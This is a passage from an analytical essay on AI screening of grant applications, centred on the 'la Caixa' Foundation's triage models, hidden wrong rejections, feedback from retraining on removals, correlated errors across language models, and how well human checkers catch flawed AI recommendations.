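In 2022 the foundation could see how every flagged proposal fared in the full process, but in 2023 it could see this only for the proposals it kept. The rescued and partly flagged proposals did badly, which suggests that most of the 63 would have failed too, but nobody can check because the 63 never received peer review. If the error rate from the shadow run still applied, they would contain 0.7 winners on average, so the foundation may have lost one good project or none. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single case.

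Science|Business reported that the foundation had used the model to screen out around one in six proposals. That figure matches the shadow run, when every proposal still got its reviews. In the first live call, the foundation removed about one in eight.

The override rate (the share of flags that reviewers rejected) rose from 26% to 36%. Reviewers may have been more careful when a real application was at stake, or the flags may have been worse. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

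There is no evidence yet that human review of flagged proposals has saved a fundable project, although Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that the results of both years highlight the importance of the reviewers in rescuing wrongly flagged proposals. The reviewers rescued 65 proposals in two years, and none of them won a grant. The 30 they sent back to peer review in 2022 were all unsuccessful, and that year they also confirmed the removal of the only flagged proposal that would have won. Winners may be so rare among flagged proposals that 65 rescues were unlikely to include many. Human review also has a legal purpose, because European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

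### The reviewers' objections

After the 2022 call, the foundation held a workshop where it showed the eligibility reviewers the full results of the shadow run. The reviewers raised several objections, which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report along with the foundation's replies.

The reviewers asked what criteria the models used. The foundation answered that the models used no criteria and relied only on statistical similarities with earlier proposals. It warned that they might flag a good proposal for being too innovative, and said it was the reviewers' job to recognise such a proposal's value. The reviewers replied that their guidelines should strongly emphasise this.

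They also worried that the models would learn the biases of the limited group of people who score proposals year after year. Before the trial, the foundation had checked its past evaluations for bias by gender, geography and other factors and found no evidence that the selection process introduced any. It was already trying to use a larger and more varied group of evaluators, but it conceded that any unconscious bias in past scores would carry over into the models.

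Another concern was that reviewers could not approach a proposal neutrally once they knew that an algorithm had rejected it. Some suggested that the foundation shouldn't tell them. The foundation refused because reviewers would then have to evaluate each proposal fully, which would defeat the purpose of a quick check. It argued that wrongly rescuing a proposal is a much less serious mistake than wrongly removing one, so reviewers should rescue a proposal whenever they have a reasonable doubt.

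This is a good reason to be lenient, but it does not remove the pressure to agree with the machine, which research on other decision systems has also examined. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest that this pressure may explain why two reviewers confirmed the removal of the flagged winner. It fits the other miss less well, because the models had not flagged that proposal, although the reviewers knew that most of the proposals they were given had at least one flag.

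Many reviewers doubted that the system was worth the effort for a call of this size. In 2023, it spared the experts at least 189 full reviews (three for each of the 63 removed proposals), but it required 196 shorter readings by eligibility reviewers. This saves time if a check takes far less time than a review, as the foundation maintains, but the 189 reviews were only about 13% of the call's total. The foundation also saw the call as a proof of concept for larger programmes. Its own innovation programme has already proved unsuitable because it had too few past proposals and their structure and evaluation criteria varied too much.

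The reviewers suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the initial screening, which they considered cheaper and fair. The foundation had discussed a lottery internally but feared that it would fund weak projects, because about 30% of the proposals at peer review were still immature. It also ruled out a lottery after peer review because it considers the interviews essential. In 2020, projects moved by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the peer-review ranking and the committees' ranking. The foundation takes this as proof that interviews add something. The movement could equally mean that either ranking is noisy, in which case a lottery among the finalists would lose less than the foundation fears.

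### Appeals and the opt-out

The 2023 rules told applicants about the AI model and the two experts, and stated that there would be no appeal. Applicants rejected by peer reviewers or committees cannot appeal either. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues nevertheless think the AI step needs an appeal route, because the eligibility reviewers read proposals only superficially and have an incentive to confirm the flag. They call its absence their major point of concern, and they also regret that applicants cannot revise and resubmit a removed proposal.

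The "la Caixa" Foundation's rules for the next two calls, *CaixaResearch Health Call 2024 Rules for Participation* (2023) and *Rules for Participation CaixaResearch Health Call 2025*, repeat the ban on appeals. The 2025 rules also link to the paper that recommends allowing appeals. They promise evaluation reports to "eligible applicants", which would exclude anyone whose proposal fails the content check. Without a report, an applicant would have little to base an appeal on, even if the foundation accepted one.

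The foundation met with a group of applicants to discuss the process and their concerns. According to *Funding by Algorithm*, it tells applicants about the AI and lets them opt out before the screening. The handbook gives no details of how opting out works, and the eligibility section of the 2025 rules does not mention it. If proposals whose applicants opt out go straight to peer review, the option could protect unusual projects. It would also appeal to applicants who know their proposals are weak, so the foundation would save less work if many people used it.

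### The calls since 2023

The ”la Caixa” Foundation has continued to use the system as the competition has grown, and reports that it removed 76 of 714 proposals in 2025. The share removed fell from 12.8% in 2023 to 10.6% in 2025 and 9.8% in 2026. Applications may have improved, the models may be flagging fewer of them, or reviewers may be overriding more of the flags. The published results omit the number of flags, so readers can't tell which explanation is right or calculate the override rate for 2025 or 2026. In 2026, one more applicant withdrew after the AI flagged the proposal, but the foundation does not explain why.

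Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend checking whether the system removes a disproportionate number of proposals led by women, and the results allow a rough version of this check. Across the 2025 and 2026 calls, 11.5% of proposals led by women dropped out at the content check (77 of 667), compared with 9.0% of those led by men (75 of 837). A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of a problem.

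The gap was wider in the peer review that followed, where 10.8% of the remaining proposals led by women reached the interviews, compared with 15.2% of those led by men. This gap is less likely to be due to chance, but it could reflect seniority or other factors rather than bias. It still deserves attention because the foundation retrains the models every year on data that include the latest peer-review scores. Counting flags by gender would let the foundation tell whether the gap at the content check comes from the models or from the people who confirm their flags.

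The ”la Caixa” Foundation has made the consequences of a removal more severe. Under its rules for 2023 to 2025, researchers whose proposals failed the content check could apply again the next year. The current rules ban the project leader and the principal investigator at each partner institution from leading a proposal in the next year's edition, so a single wrong removal can bar up to five researchers. Under the old rules, a researcher could also have resubmitted a wrongly removed project at the next call and won, which would have alerted the foundation to a possible mistake. The ban delays any such attempt by a year, unless someone outside the original team leads it.

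## Why do wrong rejections stay hidden, and how do they add up?

When a funder turns down an application, the project usually doesn't go ahead, so no later result shows whether the decision was wrong. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known result of a case, and here the decision determines which cases get one. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) illustrated the problem with bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. The cases with known results are therefore not a random sample of all cases, and a model that looks accurate on them may do much worse on the rest.

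D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from lending that is closer to grants. As a graduate student, he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning in making small loans. If a loan officer had approved an application that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but there was no such record for applications that the officer had refused and the model would have approved, because no loan was made.

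Before launch, evaluators can test AI triage against the decisions people made on past applications. After launch, the AI screens applications first, so there is no human decision to check its rejections against.

When triage removes a grant application, the funder doesn't learn what verdict reviewers and a panel would have reached, or what the project would have achieved. The funder can still get the verdict by paying reviewers to read the application, but it can learn what the project would achieve only if someone funds it. That remains unknown for almost every rejected project, whether triage or a panel rejected it.

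A funder can learn little about wrong rejections from the records of the applications that remain. In the earlier example, triage removed 10 of 100 applications, and the full process advanced 18 of the other 90. Recall was 100% if none of the 10 deserved to advance, and 64% (18 out of 28) if all of them did. The true figure was 90%, but the funder could not work that out from the 90 applications it kept.

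### Filling the gap with statistics

Statistical methods can narrow the range, but they rely on assumptions that triage tends to break. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only under two conditions. Applications let through must be neither better nor worse than rejected ones that look the same on file, and every type of application must have some chance of getting through.

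Human decisions often violate the condition about similar files, because a judge or loan officer may act on unrecorded information. Software decisions meet the condition better, since the funder has the exact text given to the model. However, anyone who confirms or rejects a flag reintroduces unrecorded information.

The requirement that every type has a chance is harder to meet. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this assumption rarely reasonable, because cases that people find very easy to turn away never appear in the labelled data. If a model flags every proposal of a certain kind and the human checkers always agree with it, those proposals will be missing from the data too.

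Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. It takes the cases that the most lenient person let through and tests how well a model would have chosen among them. This suits courts, where many judges handle similar cases and some release far more defendants than others. A funder with only one triage model lacks a more lenient one whose decisions could supply the missing results.

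The effect of missing outcomes also depends on what a model learns to predict. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated decisions like those at a child maltreatment hotline, where staff find out the outcome only for the cases they take up. Hiding the other outcomes during training made every method worse except a model that only imitated the staff's decisions, which are always recorded. The ”la Caixa” Foundation's classifiers also imitate people, since they learned from peer-review scores. That protected them from missing data while every proposal received a score, but triage now leaves some proposals unscored.

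### Why the errors go unnoticed

Even funded projects take years to produce results. According to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, grants in the Health Research Call run for three years, and the foundation retrains its models annually. It will therefore have retrained them about three times before the first projects chosen under live triage are complete. Wider benefits take longer still. *Funding by Algorithm* reports that the Research Council of Norway found societal impact hard to trace because delays are long and people who use research often do not acknowledge it.

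Funders also miss results from work they supported. The same handbook reports that the Novo Nordisk Foundation searched for publications from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned its support. It found 3,427 that researchers had not reported to it, and only 55% of those gave a grant reference. If a foundation can miss thousands of papers that credit it by name, it is unlikely to notice a good project that it rejected and someone else funded.

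Low success rates also hide errors. According to the handbook, the Health Research Call usually has more than 600 proposals and 25 to 33 awards. A rejected applicant who had a 5% chance has little reason to suspect that the software made a mistake. The funder's totals look normal too. If triage removed three proposals that would have won in a call with 30 awards, the funder would still make 30.

Applicants could supply some of the missing evidence if they knew why they were rejected, but Nagarajappa and colleagues point out that those removed at screening receive no substantive assessment of their work.

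The way a funder measures success can make matters worse. *Funding by Algorithm* describes the ”la Caixa” system as evaluating itself, in the sense that each rejected proposal is a "win" because it needs no further human input after the AI has flagged it and two experts have agreed. This is a fair measure of work saved, but it would be useless as a measure of accuracy, because a wrong rejection that both experts confirm also counts as a win, and a system that removed more good proposals could score higher.

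Without extra reviewing, the best clue that a project was wrongly removed is that it later wins money elsewhere. The funder would have to look for such cases, and a later award wouldn't prove the removal was wrong, because the applicants may have improved the proposal in the meantime. The project may also never win that award if the next funder's software makes the same mistake.

### One model's mistake and one reviewer's

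Individual reviewers have biases, but each reviewer affects only a few proposals. In 2023, the Health Research Call had around 200 remote reviewers for 430 proposals. Each proposal got at least three reviews, so the average reviewer read six or seven. A reviewer who undervalued qualitative research, for example, would have given one of the three or more scores on each of those proposals. A triage model with the same bias would apply it to all 493 proposals in the call.

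Reviewers can share prejudices too, especially if they trained in the same field, but they still disagree with each other. Although this is unfair to applicants who draw harsh reviewers, a good proposal rejected one year may do better the next with different ones.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues list consistency among the requirements for a trustworthy system, meaning that the model should produce the same output if it receives the same proposal again. Consistency makes the system easier to test and treats applicants alike within a round. But if the model wrongly flags a proposal, it will do so again next year unless the applicant rewrites the proposal or the funder changes the model.

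The same applies between funders. Suppose a team submits a good proposal to three funders, each using a triage model that wrongly removes one in five good proposals. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, all three will remove the proposal 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the funders use the same model in the same way, the figure is 20%.

No group of funders is known to share a triage model, but some might come to. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest that the ”la Caixa” Foundation could export its screening to other funding organisations. Funders that want to run a language model on their own machines also have a limited choice. Gemma 3 27B had the highest agreement with reviewers in both the British and the Swedish tests, so two funders that followed this evidence independently would have picked the same model.

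### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

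Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But the result gives little reason to expect that better models will make more varied mistakes.

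The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked their quarter at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a different language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable, so 20% is not an error rate.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) provide newer evidence, also from hiring. They gave ten open models a job advertisement and two candidates, and asked which candidate to call back. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If every model's preference were an independent coin toss, this would happen to about 1% of candidates.

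The study tested a base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further to be useful as an assistant. Funders would normally use the post-trained kind. Exclusion rose from 5.6% with the base versions to 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

Most of that increase may be benign. Bone and colleagues attribute it mainly to the post-trained models agreeing more about candidates' skills and qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates. With the post-trained versions, exclusion averaged 20.1% for candidates whose graduation dates implied they were over 45, and 14.5% for those under 35. An audit of one employer's model would show that model's bias but not how many other employers' models shared it.

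Neither study tested grant applications. The nearest evidence comes from the Swedish fellowships, where language models agreed with one another more than with the experts. This shows that the models had something in common that the experts did not share, but it doesn't show how many good proposals several funders would all reject. Different types of software might agree with each other less than language models do. In the Indian screening test, Nagarajappa and colleagues found that the keyword rules kept 220 of the 959 proposals that the language model removed.

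Correlated errors can benefit some applicants. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, where each firm had one post to fill, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because several firms wanted the same people, who could choose among them. Funders with fixed budgets would likewise fund about as many projects as before, so shared errors would mainly change which projects every funder rejects.

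A funder also shouldn't choose a poor model just to differ from other funders. The simulated firms hired the best-rated applicants most often when they all used recent, accurate models from different companies, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did. Among the arrangements that used language models, the firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

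Models are also less useful for checking each other because they make similar errors. When Kim and colleagues had models mark each other's answers, the marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In triage, a second model might approve a wrong removal for the same reason the first one proposed it.

### Retraining on the system's own removals

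Errors can also build up inside one funder's system. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues explain that, as the ”la Caixa” system evolves, the models' examples of weak proposals will come from those with the lowest peer-review scores and those already discarded at the AI stage. The team regards the discarded proposals as representative of the bottom group even though they have no score, and relies on the human experts to curate the data.

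The foundation has a good reason to include the removed proposals, because without them the training data would contain fewer and fewer examples of truly immature work. But including them means that each wrong removal trains the model to treat similar proposals as weak. If the foundation's estimate that about 30% of proposals at peer review are immature held in 2023, the 63 removed proposals, which were never scored, would make up roughly a third of that year's new examples of weak proposals.

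This can distort the training data. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals each of kinds A and B, and 30 of each kind are weak. The model removes 40 of kind A and 20 of kind B regardless of quality. Reviewers then assess the rest correctly.

| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in reality | 30 | 30 |
| Removed by the model | 40 | 20 |
| Found weak by reviewers | 18 of 60 | 24 of 80 |
| Recorded as weak if removals count as weak | 58 | 44 |

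The two kinds of proposal are equally good, but the next training set labels 58% of A and 44% of B as weak. The errors that caused this difference don't appear in the records. Of the 60 removed proposals, 42 were not weak, an elusion rate of 70%. If the funder tests the retrained model on these records, the test will count all 60 removals as correct and give a higher score to a model that repeats them.

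What happens next depends on how the retrained model turns the records into flags. Here are three possibilities if the funder always removes 60 proposals and the applications do not change.

| Retraining rule | Round 1 (A, B) | Round 2 (A, B) | Round 3 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each kind in proportion to its recorded weakness | 40, 20 | 34, 26 | 32, 28 |
| Remove the kind with the worse record first | 40, 20 | 60, 0 | 60, 0 |
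| Remove in proportion, but learn only from reviewed proposals | 40, 20 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

Under the proportional rule, the gap fades because the correct reviews dilute the false labels. If the model removes the worse-looking kind first, the gap triples and then persists. A real model uses the whole text, and its result would probably fall between these extremes.

One condition explains the first two results. If the model removes a share r of one kind, the records will show a share 0.3 + 0.7r of that kind as weak, so a 20-point gap in removals becomes a 14-point gap in the records. The gap in removals grows if the new model turns those 14 points into more than 20, persists if it turns them into exactly 20, and fades if it turns them into fewer.

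Machine-learning theorists study such feedback loops under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the data on which people later train or judge the model. A general result is that repeated retraining reaches a stable outcome if the data respond weakly enough to the model's decisions. That outcome can still be unfair, as with 60 removals of A and none of B.

A shrinking gap can also be misleading. Suppose the funder sets no limit on removals, and the model removes the recorded share of each kind. It would remove 58% of A and 44% of B in the second round, then about 71% and 61% in the third. The gap narrows from 14 points to about 10 because both shares are rising toward 100%.

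Learning only from reviewed proposals works perfectly here because the model's removals were unrelated to quality. In practice, triage removes many weak proposals, so the reviewed proposals of a given kind would make that kind look better than it is. Learning this way also fails if the model removes every proposal of one kind, because the funder would then have no new reviews to correct the model.

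Human checkers weaken the loop because each proposal they rescue receives a peer-review score. But they rescue only proposals whose rejection they doubt, and those scores provide little evidence about the rejections nobody questioned. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warn that later rounds could amplify any bias the model learned from past reviews. The example supports this warning but suggests that amplification is a risk rather than a certainty.

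### Human panels miss their mistakes too

Defenders of AI triage can fairly reply that human panels have always rejected most applications without learning what the projects would have achieved. The bail and lending examples concern human decisions, and people also learn from their own past choices. A panel that rarely funds an unusual method will have few successes to remember when it reviews another proposal that uses it.

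Triage removes information that the old process produced. When a panel rejects a project, it usually leaves several scores and written reports, and differences between the reviewers may show that the decision was close. A project removed before review leaves only a model's output and perhaps a short note from a checker. The model's mistakes can also affect more projects than any single reviewer's could.

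However, a model's mistakes are easier to study than a panel's, if a funder wants to find them. D'Amour notes that people can run an AI system on cases that have already been decided, but cannot find out how a loan officer who had AI assistance would have decided the same case without it. A funder can run its triage model on every application from the years before launch and list the eventual winners it would have removed, but it could not reconvene an old panel and expect the members to judge as if for the first time.

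Those old applications are useful only while they resemble the new ones. After launch, the model determines which applications get full reviews, so a funder that wants current evidence about those the model removes has to send some of them to reviewers anyway.

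## Do the people who check the recommendations catch the errors?

Most funders that use AI on applications guard against its mistakes by leaving the decision to a person. This works only if that person notices when a recommendation is wrong and overrides it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one would have judged differently alone. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it can cause. People may follow bad advice (an error of commission), or they may miss a problem because the machine did not point it out (an error of omission). In triage, confirming a wrong flag is an error of commission. Omissions matter less there because unflagged proposals go to reviewers anyway. They matter more with software that monitors running grants, since staff may stop looking for problems it doesn't report.

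### The MIT Solve experiment

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test to grant triage. In the test, 228 people screened 48 of the 531 entries to the 2024 health challenge run by MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social entrepreneurs. The screeners were 72 MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates and 156 business students or recent business graduates.

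Entries had to meet five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, and two were matters of judgement, such as whether the entry was good enough to send to an external reviewer. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing 20 entries and failing 28.

Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, the AI's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with written reasons. A timer on the screen counted down two and a half minutes for each entry. The screeners made 3,002 decisions. The table shows how often their decisions matched the AI's recommendation, which they did not see in the "No AI" condition.

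| AI's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The written reasons raised overall agreement with the AI by only two points, but the increase came from rejections on matters of judgement, which are the recommendations a funder should worry about most. People passed 76% of the entries that the AI recommended failing on these grounds when they worked alone, but only 44% when they could read its reasons. The effect was about as strong among the MIT Solve experts as among the students.

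Reasons made little difference on the factual criteria, perhaps because screeners could check those themselves. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Anyone can look for a prototype in an application, but checking a claim that a project lacks promise takes about as much work as judging the project.

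Screeners who followed the AI more often may have been right to reject some of the extra entries, since MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half and people working alone passed 68%. The researchers compared the decisions with the views of independent experts, but their conclusions have changed between versions of the paper. In the first, screeners who saw only the recommendation chose better entries than either of the other groups. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both AI groups did better than people alone. According to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version returns to the first result and adds that written reasons substantially increased false negatives, meaning entries that the screeners rejected but the expert panel would have advanced.

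All three versions report that adding reasons to a recommendation did not improve decisions. It is less certain whether recommendations with reasons lead to better or worse decisions than no AI.

MIT Solve now uses an AI tool to sort live applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". According to its report *Did AI Get It Right?*, staff must decide only the last group, although they also check the AI's work. In *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, MIT Solve reports that the tool halved screening time for more than 2,900 applications in 2025 while maintaining quality. It also warns that persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential.

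### When child-welfare staff overrode wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced more encouraging evidence. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most cases. Very high scores carry a "mandatory" label, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip investigating those cases. For more than a year, the software miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

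In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions, using records of 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families in these investigations, they opened a case or provided services for more than half of those scored too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the staff's suspicions were often justified.

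A score that is too low is like a wrong flag in triage, because both steer people away from a case that deserves attention. The hotline staff caught many of these errors, which seems to contradict the MIT Solve result. Several differences between the two settings help explain the discrepancy.

Most importantly, hotline staff had other information. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the software had misread them. Someone checking a flagged grant proposal usually reads the same text as the model. They can notice that the software skipped half the document, but they are less likely to notice when the model has read everything and undervalued an unusual idea, because they may undervalue it for the same reason.

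The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this experience was important and do not know whether people hired later would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but the researchers think it might equally have discouraged staff from looking at the original records.

The two studies also define a wrong recommendation differently. In Allegheny County, a score was wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated. The study therefore shows that people can notice faulty data, but it is weaker evidence of whether they notice when a model working as designed gets a case wrong. Staff still investigated more than half of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, though some may have deserved investigation because a case just below the threshold can still be serious.

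Who takes part in a study also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four had experts do tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake. This fits the hotline result. But the MIT Solve experts were also judging the kind of entries they normally see, and they followed the AI about as much as the students did. The short time limit may be part of the reason, since De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that links over-reliance to time pressure and complex tasks.

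### Evidence from medicine and newer studies

Medical studies often have a correct answer for each case, so researchers can count how many decisions AI advice improves and how many it makes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. They switched from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times.

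In the study, the rate of automation bias was 7% (38 of 560 assessments), but the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right. A funder would want to know the rate among cases where the AI was wrong, which must be higher. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The ”la Caixa” system also explains its recommendations visually, with charts that score each section of a proposal. The MIT Solve results may not apply to these charts, which contain no written argument, but neither study gives a funder grounds to assume that the charts help checkers find errors.

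A May 2026 study by Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues examined explanations written by language models. According to a summary by Science to Startup, a site that tracks research papers, the explanations made people rely more on the AI even when it was wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. This matches the MIT Solve finding. The MIT Solve experiment used GPT-4, which is several generations old. A newer model would probably make better recommendations but also write more convincing reasons for the bad ones, so it is hard to predict whether checkers would do better or worse with it.

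The effort of disagreeing also affects whether checkers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recognise a similar incentive in triage, where a checker who agrees with the algorithm does not have to justify a decision. A funder could reduce this incentive by asking for the same short explanation whether the checker confirms or rejects a flag.

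### Human oversight as a policy

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments rely on human checks without evidence that they work. He reviewed 41 documents that require or recommend such checks, including 23 laws and bills. According to most research, he argues, people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty algorithms. Agencies gain a false sense of security, and they and their suppliers can shift the blame for errors onto junior staff.

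The Allegheny County study is a partial counterexample to Green's claim, and some of the documents he reviewed concern the same tool. But his claim is about reliability, and the county's staff were not a reliable check, because they let more than half of the wrong mandatory labels stand. The county's good results also depended on features, such as access to the original records, that a rule requiring "a human in the loop" would not guarantee.

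Green would keep human checks, but he would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. Public approval makes more sense for a government agency than for a private foundation, but any funder could collect the evidence by testing its checkers in the same shadow run as its model.

### What the override rate can show

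The override rate is the easiest figure to collect about human review, but it is easy to misread because it depends on both the model and the people who check its flags. The table shows five imaginary funders, each with 100 flags. A flag is wrong if the full process would have advanced the proposal.

| | Wrong flags | Wrong flags rejected by checkers | Correct flags rejected by checkers | Override rate | Good proposals lost |
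|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, alert checkers | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4% | 0 |
| Poor model, passive checkers | 30 | 2 | 2 | 4% | 28 |
| Good model, cautious checkers | 4 | 4 | 22 | 26% | 0 |
| Poor model, alert checkers | 30 | 24 | 2 | 26% | 6 |
| Poor model, checkers who choose at random | 30 | 8 | 18 | 26% | 22 |

An override rate of 4% can mean that the funder loses no good proposals or that it loses 28, and a rate of 26% is equally ambiguous.

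The ”la Caixa” checkers also rejected 26% of flags in 2022 (30 of 116), but the results of the shadow run are more informative than that rate. They resemble the third row because none of the 30 proposals reached the interviews. They differ from it because the checkers missed the most important error, the flag on a proposal that later won funding. One miss is too little evidence to call the checkers inattentive.

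The rise to 36% in 2023 (35 of 98) may be due to chance. Even if neither the model nor the checkers had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eight.

The rate also doesn't show how often each reader doubted a flag, because a flag is rejected if either of the two readers doubts it. If the readers doubted flags independently, each would have doubted about 14% of them in 2022 and 20% in 2023. If they always agreed, the figures would be 26% and 36%. One reader might also be responsible for most of the rejections. A funder can distinguish these cases by recording each reader's decision separately.

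The override rate is still useful as a warning. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues want checkers to be able to report when they have to rescue a disproportionate number of proposals. A sudden rise in overrides is worth investigating whatever the cause. But the warning depends on the checkers' attention, so the rate might not rise if the model gets worse while the checkers grow passive.

Checkers may grow more passive as the model improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes researchers' argument that people need much more compensation to stay vigilant when AI errors are rare, because nearly all their effort goes into checking correct output. The ”la Caixa” checkers had only one future winner to find among the 2022 flags. A falling override rate could therefore mean that the model has improved, the checkers have stopped looking closely, or both.

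### Testing the checkers

A funder can measure the checkers' performance separately from the model's by testing the checkers on proposals whose quality it already knows. It mixes these proposals into the flagged pile, marks them as flagged, and counts how many the checkers would remove. It should tell the checkers beforehand that the pile contains test cases, but not which ones.

The ”la Caixa” Foundation did something close to this in 2022, when it gave its checkers 13 unflagged proposals along with the flagged ones. The checkers wrongly discarded an unflagged proposal that later won funding. An override rate would not have revealed this mistake, because there was no flag to override. Thirteen proposals are too few to estimate how often checkers make such mistakes. Even if they correctly kept 20 good test proposals out of 20, their true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, so a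 funder would have to combine the results of several rounds.

The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. A typical past winner is too easy, since experienced checkers know what winners look like and may recognise the proposal. Both projects that the ”la Caixa” checkers missed were unlike the usual winners. Past winners that the model would flag make better test cases. A funder can find them by running the model on an old round that it was not trained on. If the funder uses proposals from the current round, it has to send them to peer review whatever the checkers decide, so that no applicant loses a grant because of a test.

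Planted cases might also keep checkers alert. In an interview with the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, a researcher proposes adding a modest number of deliberate errors to AI output for this purpose. The idea is untested, and too many planted errors could make checkers distrust a good model.

Funders can also have checkers record a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, then count how often the checkers change their minds and in which direction, as the pathology study did. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that deciding first also reduces over-reliance. Several MIT Solve screeners asked for this arrangement in interviews after the experiment, although Lane and colleagues note that it could take more time and effort. Deciding first need not make the advice less useful. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first and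 as a second opinion, though neither arrangement clearly did better than the AI alone.

A funder can also hide the flag from some checkers, chosen at random, and compare their decisions with those of checkers who see it. Both groups must also review unflagged proposals, or they will guess that every proposal has a flag. The MIT Solve experiment used this kind of comparison. When the AI recommended failing an entry, 38% of people who could not see its advice failed it, compared with 60% of those who saw only the recommendation and 65% of those who also saw the reasons.

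The ”la Caixa” Foundation objected that hiding flags would restore the full workload. That is a good reason not to hide every flag, but a test needs to hide far fewer. Suppose the foundation received 98 flags a year, as in 2023, and hid 15 of them each year for two years. If seeing a flag raised the removal rate from 38% to 65%, as the AI's advice with reasons did at MIT Solve, the test would have about a four in five chance of detecting the effect. Two readers would assess each of the 15 proposals, mixed with 15 unflagged ones so that readers couldn't tell which had been flagged. This would take 60 longer readings a year, while the other 83 flags would still get the quick check. A smaller effect would take more years to detect.

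Such a test measures how strongly the flag influences checkers, but not whether it makes their decisions better or worse. To find that out, the foundation would also have to send the test proposals to peer review, including those the checkers wanted to remove.

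## How have errors in other funding and benefit systems come to light?

If a funder does not run such tests, its errors come to light only when somebody else notices them. Three public bodies outside research review have used software to cancel grants, share out school money or pick welfare applications for investigation. Court records, press reports and the bodies' own disclosures show what went wrong and who noticed.

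### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

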